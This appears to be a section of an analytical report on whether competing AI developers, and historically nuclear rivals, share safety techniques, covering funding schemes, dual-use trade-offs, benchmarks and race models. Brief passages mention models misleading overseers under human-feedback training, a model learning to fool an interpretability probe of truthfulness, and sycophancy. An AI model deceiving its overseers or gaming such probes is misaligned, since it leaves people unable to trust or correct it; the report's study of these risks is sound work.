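Outside funding is the simplest remedy, but in the hazard example it may not lower the hazard. Each developer does research until its hazard falls to k/(1 + t), and knowledge from outside counts toward that reduction. At full spillover, the two developers together do 3.00 units of research. If a government funds one unit and publishes the results, they do only 2.00 units and the total hazard stays at 0.04. The grant lowers the hazard only if it funds more than the 3.00 units the developers would have done without it.

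Paying part of the developers' own costs works better in the model. A subsidy covering half of each developer's research costs halves k and therefore the total hazard, bringing it to the joint optimum for two developers. With five developers, the subsidy would have to cover 80%. Tsoy also finds that subsidies raise both safety training and profits, at the taxpayer's expense. A minimum safety standard raises safety training without public money, but a strict one could slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. To subsidize safety research, the government must distinguish it from a company's other work, and companies have an incentive to stretch the definition.

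Grants to outside researchers don't replace companies' own research if they fund work the companies wouldn't do. OpenAI gave this reason when it committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK government's AI Security Institute. It said outside teams can explore ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organisation's roadmap", according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's February 2026 announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, put the project's total at more than £27 million and its first grants at 60 projects in eight countries. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* lists Anthropic and Amazon Web Services among the other backers. Direct rivals are therefore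 paying into the same fund, and a government body runs the selection of projects.

The companies' own joint effort is smaller. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that runs a confidential exchange of safety information. In October 2023 they and several philanthropic funders set up the AI Safety Fund with a little over $10 million, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The independent Meridian Institute ran the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Forum then took over.

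The fund has awarded two rounds of grants. It called for second-round proposals in late 2024 and announced the recipients in December 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Eleven projects, chosen from over 100 proposals, received more than $5 million in total, or roughly half a million dollars each. Judging by their titles, most measure dangers, such as how well AI agents can carry out cyberattacks. At least one earlier project produced a usable tool, a test of whether AI models could help someone do dangerous work with viruses, according to the Forum's *Latest from the FMF*.

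Measuring danger is a sensible use of a joint fund, because every developer can use the same test and sharing it is unlikely to make rivals speed up. But the sums are small. OpenAI's single contribution to the Alignment Project equals about three quarters of the AI Safety Fund's original budget, including philanthropic money. A voluntary fund also doesn't remove free riding, since each company still decides how much to put in. In the hazard example, voluntary payments into a common fund produce 3.00 units of research in total, the same as publishing everything and less than the 3.69 that would suit both developers.

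Governments can pay for larger efforts. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the two countries committed C$300 million in September 2026 to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. LawZero is developing a system called Scientist AI to monitor and restrain other AI systems. The commitment to this one organisation is more than ten times the size of the AI Safety Fund. Giving one team that much makes sense if the best-shot rule applies and the team is likely to succeed. The Alignment Project's 60 small grants make more sense if nobody knows which approach will work.

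A company that supplies all the rivals may also have a reason to pay. Nvidia, which makes the chips most AI developers use, has pledged $50 million of computing a year for five years to British safety research, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety*. It sells to developers whoever wins, so a technique that helps them all does not put it at a competitive disadvantage. But it has pledged access to its own products, and researchers also need salaries.

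### Insurers and standards bodies

Insurers also don't care which of their customers wins. Trout points to American car insurers, which jointly fund an institute that rates vehicles' crash protection and develops safer designs. Three insurers with 80% of the market could organise this funding far more easily than hundreds of millions of drivers could, and the insurers save money whichever manufacturer adopts the results.

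Trout proposes that governments require leading AI companies to insure themselves against catastrophic accidents, preferably through a single mutual insurer that the companies own together. The mutual would then do safety research for all of them, so they wouldn't have to worry about results leaking to rivals, and everyone who benefits would share the cost. Trout, who works for a company that sells AI insurance, concedes that insurers wouldn't fund speculative methods unrelated to their customers' existing products. Public grants would still have to pay for that work, which includes some of the exploratory research most likely to go unfunded.

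A mutual insurer could do more to get techniques used. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators realised that an accident at one plant could ruin them all. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, does research and spreads good practice. Operators must belong to the institute to buy a policy from the industry's mutual insurer, and the institute's inspections affect their premiums. Trout regards this as an unusually effective case of self-regulation, but stresses that government regulators, who can revoke a licence, remain an important check. No authority can reliably stop a careless AI developer in another country the way a regulator can shut down a careless plant.

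In September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body to set standards for the industry, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. They are modelling it on the American organisation that regulates brokers and investment firms. Such a body could require its members to use a shared safety technique, which a research fund can't do. It would be least useful if the developer creating most of the hazard declined to join.

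## What if the technique also makes the rival more capable?

The techniques discussed so far make a rival safer, and the rival goes faster only if it chooses to. A dual-use technique directly speeds up the rival's development. For example, a method that makes training more reliable may prevent accidents and also reduce failed training runs, so whoever adopts it builds stronger systems sooner.

Take the example with fixed speeds again. Both developers move at 0.4, b is 0, and only developer 1 has a technique that halves its hazard per unit of speed. Now suppose that sharing the technique also raises developer 2's speed by a fraction s. Developer 1 already uses the technique, so its speed of 0.4 includes any such gain. After the gift, the total hazard is

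0.4 + 0.2·s,

and developer 1's chance of winning falls from one half to 1/(2 + s).

| Choice | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff to developer 1 | Payoff to developer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 45% | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Share, s = 0 | 33% | 0.335 | 0.335 |
| Share, s = 15% | 35% | 0.303 | 0.348 |
| Share, s = 30% | 37% | 0.274 | 0.357 |
| Share, s = 60% | 41% | 0.229 | 0.366 |
| Share, s = 100% | 45% | 0.183 | 0.366 |

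Developer 1 gains by sharing only if s is below about 30%. At 30%, sharing removes 0.14 of hazard and lowers developer 1's chance of winning by about 6.5 points, which is the most it can lose and still break even. The total hazard falls as long as s is below 100%, the point where doubling the rival's speed cancels out halving its danger per unit of speed. Between 30% and 100%, sharing makes everyone safer, including the public, but leaves developer 1 worse off overall.

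In that range, the rival could afford to pay for the technique. When b is 0, the two payoffs add up to the chance of survival, so sharing raises their sum whenever it lowers the hazard. With s at 60%, sharing loses developer 1 0.046 and gains developer 2 0.091, so a licence fee worth between 0.05 and 0.09 of the prize would leave both better off. Developer 1 also has more reason to share if it has a stake in the rival's win. With b = 0.5, it gains from sharing as long as s is below about 60%.

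The limits depend on how much safer the technique makes its user.

| Reduction in danger per unit of speed | Largest speed gain at which the giver benefits | Largest speed gain at which total hazard falls |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 11% |
| 50% | 30% | 100% |
| 90% | 78% | 900% |

A weak safety technique is worth sharing only if it barely speeds up the rival. If it cuts danger by a tenth and makes the rival 12% faster, sharing it makes everyone less safe. A very good technique can be worth sharing from the public's point of view even if it speeds up the rival enormously, but its owner will often refuse to share it.

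A technique that also adds capability changes which developer is the best recipient. A developer already moving as fast as it can is a good recipient for a pure safety technique, but if the technique raises its top speed, the developer will probably use all of the extra speed. A developer that was holding back for safety reasons gains nothing from a higher top speed, although it may still speed up because its system has become safer.

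### Did training on human feedback speed up the race?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known case. Developers train one model to predict people's ratings of answers, then use its predictions to train the chatbot. OpenAI researchers who worried about the safety of advanced AI developed much of the method for language models. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months after its release.

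Paul Christiano, who worked on the method at OpenAI and led the team for part of that time, still defends the work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He argues that researchers can't make much progress on harder problems of control until they have tried the basic solutions and seen how they fail. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use the same ingredients. He also thinks avoiding the method would only have postponed progress. People would have underestimated the underlying models for longer, and investment would then have risen more abruptly.

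Christiano expects safety research to contribute only a small part of total capability progress, because few people do it and they aren't trying to make AI more powerful. His self-described wild guess is that his work at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

In the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one critic argued that human feedback was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and its much less popular predecessor, GPT-3. He said ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft, and estimated that it had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and because the public hadn't noticed how much the models had improved since GPT-3. He thought training on good example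 dialogues would have worked about as well.

The participants looked for evidence by comparing two versions of an OpenAI model from the same year, one trained on examples and the other with human feedback. Christiano thought the difference was modest, but other commenters pointed out that OpenAI might also have changed the training data, so the comparison couldn't isolate the effect of the method. The critic later argued that Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved too badly to be commercially viable. He took it as a sign of what companies could achieve without human feedback, but he was relying on another commenter's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

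The two sides ended up closer than they began. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano accepted that range. He guessed the $10 billion might bring AGI forward by a week or two, and that OpenAI could have delayed AGI by one to four weeks by not releasing ChatGPT at all. The critic thought the $10 billion was three to five times as harmful as the average AI investment, because more of it went directly toward AGI.

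In Gan's scenario, a month of safety research at the baseline rate multiplies later hazard by about 0.92. If safety knowledge had been growing at that rate before the dangerous period, starting the period one to four weeks earlier would raise the hazard by about 2% to 8%. Human feedback would have had to cut the hazard by at least that much to be worthwhile. This is only a rough guide, since the number of weeks and the rate are both guesses.

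It is also unclear how much human feedback reduces the risk of catastrophe. The method discourages behaviour that looks bad to human raters, but they can miss bad behaviour that looks fine. Critics worry that the method hides problems and gives developers false confidence. Christiano answers that researchers can still study models trained without it, and that the method makes it easier to produce realistic examples of models misleading their overseers.

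Another commenter argued that safety researchers' work on human feedback achieved nothing if companies would have adopted the method anyway, and was harmful if they wouldn't have. Christiano rejected the dilemma because it matters when and how a method arrives, and because harm has to be weighed against benefits. His logic is right. Both s and the hazard removed should include only what the rival wouldn't have gained by itself, so sharing a technique that rivals were about to discover has little effect on either safety or speed.

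### Should developers publish interpretability research?

People have a similar dispute over whether to publish interpretability research, which studies models' internal workings. The main reason to publish is that a tool for detecting deception is useful to every developer, and outside researchers can find its mistakes. The main objection is that engineers who understand why a model works may be able to build a better or cheaper one, for example by removing parts that do little.

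Unlike human feedback, much interpretability research has no obvious commercial use when it is published, so the developer is taking a chance on what others will do with it. Suppose a tool would cut a rival's danger per unit of speed by 10%, but the rival's engineers might also find a way to use it to go 50% faster. In the two-developer model, the developer that shares the tool gains on average if the probability of that speedup is below about 12%, and sharing reduces the average chance of catastrophe if it is below about 24%.

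A rival could also make the tool unreliable by using it in training. A commenter on Christiano's post imagined developers rewarding a model whenever a probe of its internal activity indicated that it was being truthful. The model might learn to satisfy the probe, which would make its internal workings harder to understand. A developer that shares such a tool should therefore explain which uses could make it unreliable.

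These considerations favour publishing tools that detect particular failures first, and general findings about what makes models work well later. They don't settle when to publish findings that both help detect failures and show what makes models work well, and researchers will often have to guess which kind they have.

### Can benchmarks tell safety from capability?

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions or tasks. Developers often cite scores on safety benchmarks as evidence that their models have become safer, but a more capable model may score better without any safety work. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use that term for presenting capability gains as safety progress, whether or not anyone intends to mislead.

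They tested 26 chat models on standard capability benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. They used a statistical method called principal component analysis to combine the results into one capability score, which captured about 71% of the variation between models. They then measured how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to do worse on that safety benchmark.

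| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages; researchers use it to study how people could supervise stronger systems | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33% |
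| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harm and power-seeking in text adventure games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the answer the user prefers | −67% |

The average correlation among capability benchmarks was 67.5%, so the top four safety benchmarks correlated with the capability score at least as strongly as an ordinary capability test would. MT-Bench matters most for the dispute over human feedback because it gives higher scores to the kind of answers that training on human feedback teaches models to give. A higher MT-Bench score doesn't show that a technique has made a model safer than greater capability alone would.

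Sycophancy got worse as models became more capable, so a technique that reduces it works against the usual trend. Scores on the bias benchmarks had little correlation with capability, but Ren and colleagues stress that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good.

A high correlation doesn't prove that a safety technique is dual-use either. The study compared different models, whereas a developer deciding what to share needs to know what one technique does to one model. For example, the Brier score, which measures how good a model's probability estimates are, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across chat models, so it mostly reflected how accurate their answers were. But it can still show which of two methods makes the same model's confidence more realistic.

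The best way to test a technique is to apply it to a model and measure changes in safety, capability and cost. For sharing decisions, the most useful lesson of the study by Ren and colleagues is probably that intuition is unreliable. They found it hard to predict which benchmarks would track capability, and they had plausible verbal arguments on both sides of almost every research area. The study's models, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, were current in mid-2024, so the exact correlations may not hold for much stronger systems.

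### Choosing what to publish

Differential technology development is the principle of speeding up technologies that reduce danger and slowing those that increase it, to influence the order in which they arrive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002. Ren and colleagues use a related idea, differential safety progress, for technical improvements that benefit a system's safety disproportionately compared with its other properties.

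In the two-developer model, this becomes a simple rule for publishing. If a technique multiplies the rival's danger per unit of speed by m and its speed by 1 + s, publishing lowers the total hazard when

m·(1 + s) < 1.

This test for everyone's safety permits more sharing than the giver's own test, so a company that follows the principle will sometimes publish techniques to its own disadvantage.

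The rule assumes that the rival uses the whole technique, but a rival may take only the part that adds speed. Suppose a technique would halve the rival's danger per unit of speed and make it 15% faster. Developer 1 gains on average only if the chance that the rival ignores the safety part is below about 45%. A developer can improve its odds by publishing techniques whose safety part is hard to remove, or by leaving out details that only help with efficiency. If it can't leave those details out, it could share the technique only with rivals that are likely to use both parts.

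The rule also leaves out timing. Faster capability progress leaves less time for safety research, so a technique that slightly lowers the hazard at a given moment may still raise it over several years. But holding back a finding that rivals will soon make anyway gains little time and delays the safety benefit. The case for holding back is strongest when a technique has a small safety benefit, greatly speeds up capability progress, and has few other people working on it.

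Researchers also have an interest in calling their work safety research, because the label attracts funding and goodwill. A developer that wants to apply the principle seriously should therefore have people who don't benefit from publication estimate the effects on safety and speed, and should write down those estimates before seeing how others use the result.

### Is it dangerous to help the laggard catch up?

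In the two-developer model with fixed speeds, making either developer faster always adds danger. But a laggard that catches up may also behave differently. Stafford and colleagues, whose model showed that safety improvements can backfire, also compared a race in which one state leads with a race in which the two are level.

A laggard's most powerful version of the technology is about as effective as the weaker, better-understood version that a leader can deploy, but it is more dangerous because the laggard knows less about it. A laggard that catches up can therefore get the same performance more safely.

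Whether the laggard takes the risk while behind depends on enmity multiplied by the chance that one attempt with the less advanced technology ends the race, in victory or disaster. When this product is very low, nobody deploys the technology until it is completely safe. When the product is moderate, the laggard waits until it catches up, so a gap is safer than a tie. When it is high, the laggard deploys its risky version at once, so a tie is safer. Stafford and colleagues prove this for technologies whose weaker versions are fairly safe and whose most powerful versions carry an intermediate risk, if knowledge grows either slowly enough or quickly enough.

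The effect can be large. In one of their charts, deploying the most powerful version carries an 11% risk of disaster per attempt, the weaker version carries 1%, and each state has a 1% chance per period of reaching the next level of knowledge. The figures below use these values, plus an assumed 14% chance per attempt that the weaker version ends the race.

| Enmity | Chance of disaster if one state is ahead | Chance of disaster if they are level |
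|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| 0.9 | 41% | 6.8% |

When enmity is 0.9, the laggard regards losing as almost as bad as a disaster. Because it would probably lose otherwise, it deploys a version with an 11% chance of causing a disaster and only a 3% chance of winning. In this example, it starts taking this kind of risk when enmity passes about 0.79.

The leader can gain by helping its rival catch up when enmity is high. With enmity at 0.9, the leader's expected payoff rises from −0.51 when it is ahead to −0.49 when the two are level, because the lower risk of disaster slightly outweighs its lower chance of winning. With enmity at 0.5, the laggard wouldn't gamble even when behind, and letting it catch up would reduce the leader's expected payoff from −0.08 to −0.30.

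Stafford and colleagues compare a capable laggard to a runner who can win only by cutting a corner. A runner who is hopelessly behind gives up, and one who is level has too much to lose by getting caught. Helping a hopeless laggard may therefore be dangerous if it leaves the laggard capable enough to gamble but still behind.

They warn against concluding that outsiders should try to adjust the gap between great powers. Reducing enmity may work better, because in their model higher enmity never reduces the risk. They also suspect that two evenly matched states are less likely to hold back if more competitors join, since each then has a smaller chance of winning by waiting. If secrets became impossible to keep, a state with a temporary lead might take more risks to use that lead before losing it.

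A second model, in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), puts more weight on the danger of a close race. In it, states trade safety for performance as they race for a powerful military technology. If they learn each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically to win. In the model, public information about capabilities is less risky overall than private information, unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance greatly raises the chance of victory.

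Sharing a technique that brings the rivals closer together increases the danger if small differences decide the race, while sharing information about their positions may reduce it. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain in a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum that public knowledge of those positions stops a state from wrongly believing it is behind and starting a dangerous race. A leader could therefore reassure a laggard that overestimates the leader's position without giving away any technology, although the laggard would need a reason to believe what it was told.

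The two models give different results for close races mainly because a rival that has caught up has different options in each. In Stafford and colleagues' model, catching up gives the laggard a safer way to compete and a better chance of winning by waiting. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, each sacrifice of safety is more likely to decide the outcome when the rivals are level. Both effects probably apply to AI developers, since a laggard that receives better methods can build the same system more safely but may also see a real chance of overtaking the leader.

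### What people do when they fall behind

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* offers some direct evidence. The study paired 338 online participants, each playing a company, in 172 races. In every round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who went furthest won 100 units of experimental money.

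Unsafe choices also raised a player's risk of a setback that would wipe out their earnings. For someone who always chose Unsafe, this risk reached a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports that two preregistered predictions failed. Players facing a 90% maximum risk didn't choose Unsafe significantly less often than players facing 60%, and a separate test of players' attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices.

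The result in the title comes from later, exploratory analysis. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step of lead reduced a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26% in one statistical model (p = 0.048) and about 21% in another (p = 0.113). Only the first result meets the usual standard of significance, and it barely does. When the player had chosen Unsafe in the previous round and the opponent Safe, the pattern disappeared or slightly reversed.

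The opponent's behaviour was a stronger predictor. For a player who was level and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. This result held in both models (p = 0.001 and p = 0.002).

The game's rules may also explain the effect of falling behind. A setback could happen only to a player who won or tied, so a player who expected to lose risked little by choosing Unsafe and still earned more each round. In a race where a catastrophe would harm everyone, a losing developer would also suffer from its own accident. The experiment therefore only weakly supports the idea that laggards are reckless, and better supports the idea that recklessness spreads from one competitor to another. It doesn't show that helping a laggard catch up would make it more careful, because players couldn't share anything.

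### What if every lab published everything?

Giving one capability finding to one rival changes who is ahead, but if every lab published all its capability findings at once, nobody could get ahead. Gan proves that, in his model, labs that do this slow down to the pace they would choose if they acted together.

He calls this open source in its ideal form. All labs work from one shared frontier, which advances according to the average amount of research they do. A lab that does more research brings the breakthrough forward for everyone without improving its own odds of winning the commercial prize, so competing for the prize no longer gives labs a reason to speed up.

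Publication also removes the hazard externality, where a lab gets the full benefit of its speed but bears only part of the danger. When the labs share a frontier, one lab's research changes both the hazard and the finishing date by a third as much as it would if all three labs did the same research. Each lab therefore weighs danger against delay in the same proportion as the industry would.

| Gan's worst scenario, three labs | Share of compute for capability research | Time to complete the race | Chance of catastrophe |
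|---|---|---|---|
| Each lab races with its own findings | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs keep their findings, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Every lab publishes its capability findings at once | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Differential technology development, the advice to publish safety findings and withhold capability findings, applies to one finding at a time. Gan considers an industry in which everyone publishes everything, so the two conflict less than they appear to. A lab that published alone would speed up its rivals without receiving anything in return.

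Complete publication is also a strong assumption, and Gan names three ways real releases fall short of it. One is that labs often publish late, which gives them a head start. In his scenario, a lab that could use its findings for three months before its two rivals saw them would raise its chance of winning from 33% to about 38%, which would bring back part of the contest.

Labs also keep some research private, which gives them a reason to speed up again. The temptation may be greatest when everyone else publishes, since a lab could combine all its rivals' findings with its own secret ones. Gan doesn't claim that labs would publish everything without enforcement. Someone would have to check that they were holding nothing back, which is much harder than checking what they have released.

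Finally, Gan's model leaves out the fact that published findings reach foreign rivals. A foreign lab that read everything and published nothing could get ahead of the labs that had slowed down, and it might use the findings without the safety research that accompanied them. Sharing findings only with domestic labs would require keeping them from foreign ones, which would get harder as more people gained access.

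## What happened when nuclear rivals shared safety technology?

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each had good reason to fear accidents on the other side. A Soviet missile launched by mistake would have killed Americans and led to an American counterattack that killed Soviet citizens. This is the kind of shared risk in the models, so the history of nuclear weapons is some of the best evidence on whether rivals share safety techniques.

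The record is mixed. In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, examines why states with advanced nuclear safety and security technology sometimes share it and sometimes refuse. He compares four American decisions, using archival documents and interviews with nuclear scientists and officials.

| Possible recipient | Technology | Trust between the two countries' scientists | American decision |
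|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–1963 | Basic | Little | Shared |
| Russia, after the Cold War | Complex | Built up through joint work | Shared |
| China, 1990s | Complex | Limited | Withheld |
| Pakistan, around 2000 | Complex | Limited | Withheld |

### How a coded lock on a weapon works

The best-known technology in the study is the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock that stops a crew from using a nuclear weapon without permission from higher command. By 1960 the United States kept thousands of nuclear weapons in Europe, some on allied aircraft guarded by a few American soldiers. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered PALs for the weapons there.

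A nuclear weapon needs electrical power to arm and fire, and a permissive action link (PAL) holds open a switch in that circuit. Headquarters keeps the code and sends it only with the order to use the weapon. When the crew enters the right code, the PAL closes the switch and the crew can arm the weapon. A thief without the code can't fire it. Later versions use longer codes and disable the weapon after a few wrong attempts.

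A PAL guards against theft and disobedience but not against a fire or a plane crash. American warheads have other devices to protect against such accidents. A "strong link" blocks power from the detonators until it receives a pattern of signals that an accident is very unlikely to produce. A "weak link" is a part that the firing circuit needs and that fails early in a fire, so the warhead is disabled before the heat can make the strong link fail.

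The first PALs were simple electromechanical locks that engineers added to existing weapons, and a thief with time and tools might have bypassed one. Designers later put the lock deep inside the warhead, so a thief would have to take the weapon apart to get around it. That is much safer, but engineers need to know how the warhead is laid out to decide where to put the lock.

A lock also offers little protection if its owner sets an obvious code. Bruce Blair, a former American launch officer, claimed that the Air Force set the launch codes of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros for years because it worried more about delay than misuse. The Air Force denies this. Outsiders would have found it hard to tell who was right.

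### Why a description is sometimes enough

In December 1962 John McNaughton, the US Defense Department's general counsel, described the new locks in a speech at an arms control conference in Michigan. The idea was simple enough that Soviet engineers could act on it without American help. The United States could explain early PALs without compromising sensitive information about its weapons, according to Ding's account as summarised in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025). Soviet weapons later had locks too, but it is hard to say how much the American information contributed.

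Ding argues that complex technologies are harder to share than simple ones because engineers learn much of what they need by practice and can't fully write it down. Scholars call this tacit knowledge. A state that wants to pass it on has to send people to work alongside the recipient's engineers on their problems, and either side may reveal how its warheads work in the process. Hands-on help therefore requires trust between the two groups of scientists, which they usually build through years of smaller joint projects.

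Sharing safety technology can be awkward even between allies. When the United States helped France in the 1970s, US law restricted what American scientists could say about weapon design, so they used a method they called negative guidance. French scientists described their plans, and the Americans told them whether they were on the right track.

The recipient also has to trust the sender. After the attacks of September 2001, American officials considered offering PALs to Pakistan. According to press reports in 2007, the United States ended up spending almost $100 million on other help, such as helicopters, night-vision goggles and radiation detectors, and Pakistani officials worried that American locks might contain a hidden switch that could disable their weapons. In the break-even calculation, this suspicion lowers a, the chance that sharing a technique changes what the rival does.

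The complexity of a technique therefore affects both sides of that calculation. Sharing a simple idea puts the giver at almost no disadvantage, because it makes the rival's weapons safer without making them more powerful. A complex idea is closer to dual-use, since the lessons that make a warhead safer may also help the rival build a better one.

### Do politics and proliferation explain the pattern better?

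Ding presents his argument as an addition to two older explanations. One is that states share when relations are good, because a president who helps an enemy secure its arsenal invites accusations of weakness. But the United States shared the basic idea of PALs during the years of the Berlin and Cuban crises, when relations with the Soviet Union were about as bad as they ever got.

The other explanation is the risk of proliferation. Helping a new nuclear state to secure its weapons may reward it for building them and encourage others to follow. This fits Pakistan well, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't recognise it as a nuclear power and bars the recognised powers from helping anyone else to acquire nuclear weapons. It doesn't fit China, which tested its first bomb in 1964 and is recognised by the treaty.

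Ding's explanation covers all four cases, and neither of the older ones does so alone. But four cases is a small sample, and the United States was the potential giver in all of them. The two older explanations combined would also do fairly well, with politics accounting for China and proliferation for Pakistan. Russia was unusual because its warheads were already as advanced as America's, so it would have learned less than China from a leak of design information. Trust depends partly on politics, because scientists can build it only if their governments let them meet. The study makes a good case that complexity matters but doesn't show how much it matters compared with the other factors.

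### Are safer weapons easier to keep on alert?

Locks on warheads can also encourage risk compensation. A government that doubts its control over its own officers may store warheads away from their missiles, as China and Pakistan reportedly did for many years. Reliable locks remove one reason for doing so.

Suppose a PAL cuts the yearly chance that somebody uses a weapon without permission by 80%. Total danger still falls unless the state puts at least five times as many weapons on alert. The United States and the Soviet Union already had large forces ready to fire, so PALs probably made both safer. A state with no weapons on alert starts with almost no danger of unauthorized use, so any weapons it puts on alert because it trusts PALs add to the danger. This matches the earlier result that a safety technique does the most good at a developer already moving about as fast as it can.

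The worry is a reasonable argument for caution, but it is hard to test because states change their alert levels for many reasons, including new submarines and new enemies, and rarely explain the changes in public.

### What the weapons laboratories taught each other

The collapse of the Soviet Union created a different danger, the theft of nuclear material. Soviet nuclear sites had relied on armed guards, closed cities and fear of the secret police, and they often kept their records of that material on paper. In 1992 an engineer at a plant near Moscow stole about 1.5 kg of highly enriched uranium, taking so little at a time that each theft fell within the plant's expected production losses.

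In February of that year, the directors of the American weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore visited their counterparts in two formerly secret Russian cities. The laboratories began working together, first on basic science and then on protecting nuclear material. American scientists helped install radiation detectors at exits, seals that show tampering, and computer systems that track each container. None of this required either side to describe a warhead, and a thief selling uranium would have threatened both countries.

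A further agreement in 1994 covered the safety and security of the warheads themselves. The scientists kept to topics that both governments had approved, and they discussed general methods and procedures instead of particular designs. They also worked on ways to check a weapon without seeing it. In 2000, American scientists at Los Alamos showed Russian colleagues a system that measured plutonium in a closed container but kept the measurements hidden, using only red or green lights to show whether the contents met agreed criteria.

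Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos until 1997, also took part in a similar programme with China. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) recalls that China came late to nuclear science, power and security, and was eager to learn. The United States led in all three and was just as eager to resume a collaboration that the Communist revolution had interrupted in 1949. The two countries' weapons laboratories began exchanges in the mid-1990s, and in 1998 they held a joint demonstration in Beijing of modern methods for protecting nuclear material.

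The exchange programme with China ended in a spy scandal. In May 1999 a committee of the US Congress published the Cox Report, which accused China of stealing design information on America's most advanced warheads. The report's main allegations concerned espionage, and there is no good public evidence that lessons in guarding nuclear material gave away a warhead design. Later that year, federal agents arrested Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist born in Taiwan. Prosecutors eventually dropped 58 of the 59 charges against him, but by then few American officials wanted to defend laboratory exchanges with China.

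The Russian programme lasted longer. The warhead agreement expired in 2005, but work on protecting nuclear material continued. As Russia recovered economically, its officials needed American money less and objected more to American visitors. At the end of 2014, the year Russia annexed Crimea, it told the United States that it would no longer accept most of this help.

These endings fit the political explanation better than Ding's. The scientists in the Russian programme had more than a decade of shared experience, but the programme still ended after their governments fell out. Trust made cooperation on complex technology possible, but the cooperation also needed political support.

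Work against theft and terrorism has been the easiest to revive. Stanford University ran projects with Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 to 2020, and *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) lists better security against nuclear and radiological terrorism among the main topics. The US and Chinese governments opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit in Washington, reports that strategic competition has since derailed official engagement (NTI, 2026). Experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026 for an unofficial dialogue.

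### Why nuclear plant operators share their mistakes

Companies that run civilian reactors have shared safety knowledge more thoroughly than any pair of rival states, but they have not always done so. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators misread their instruments and shut off the emergency cooling, but noticed the problem in time. Engineers at the reactor's manufacturer urged it to warn other plants with the same design, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In March 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open there, the operators made the same mistake, and part of the core melted.

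The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within the year. Plants send it reports of equipment failures and near misses. Its staff pick out the events that could happen elsewhere and send every operator a description with recommendations. INPO inspectors visit plants to check whether they have acted on the recommendations, which rivals who share a technique usually can't do. They also rate each plant, and chief executives learn the ratings at a private meeting of their peers. The link to insurance described in section 5 adds a financial penalty for ignoring advice.

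Reactor owners all knew that an accident at one plant would hurt the others. After Three Mile Island, the regulator stopped licensing new reactors for about a year and required expensive changes at plants that had no part in the accident. American law also requires every reactor owner to help pay for damages from a serious accident at any other reactor once that plant's own insurance runs out.

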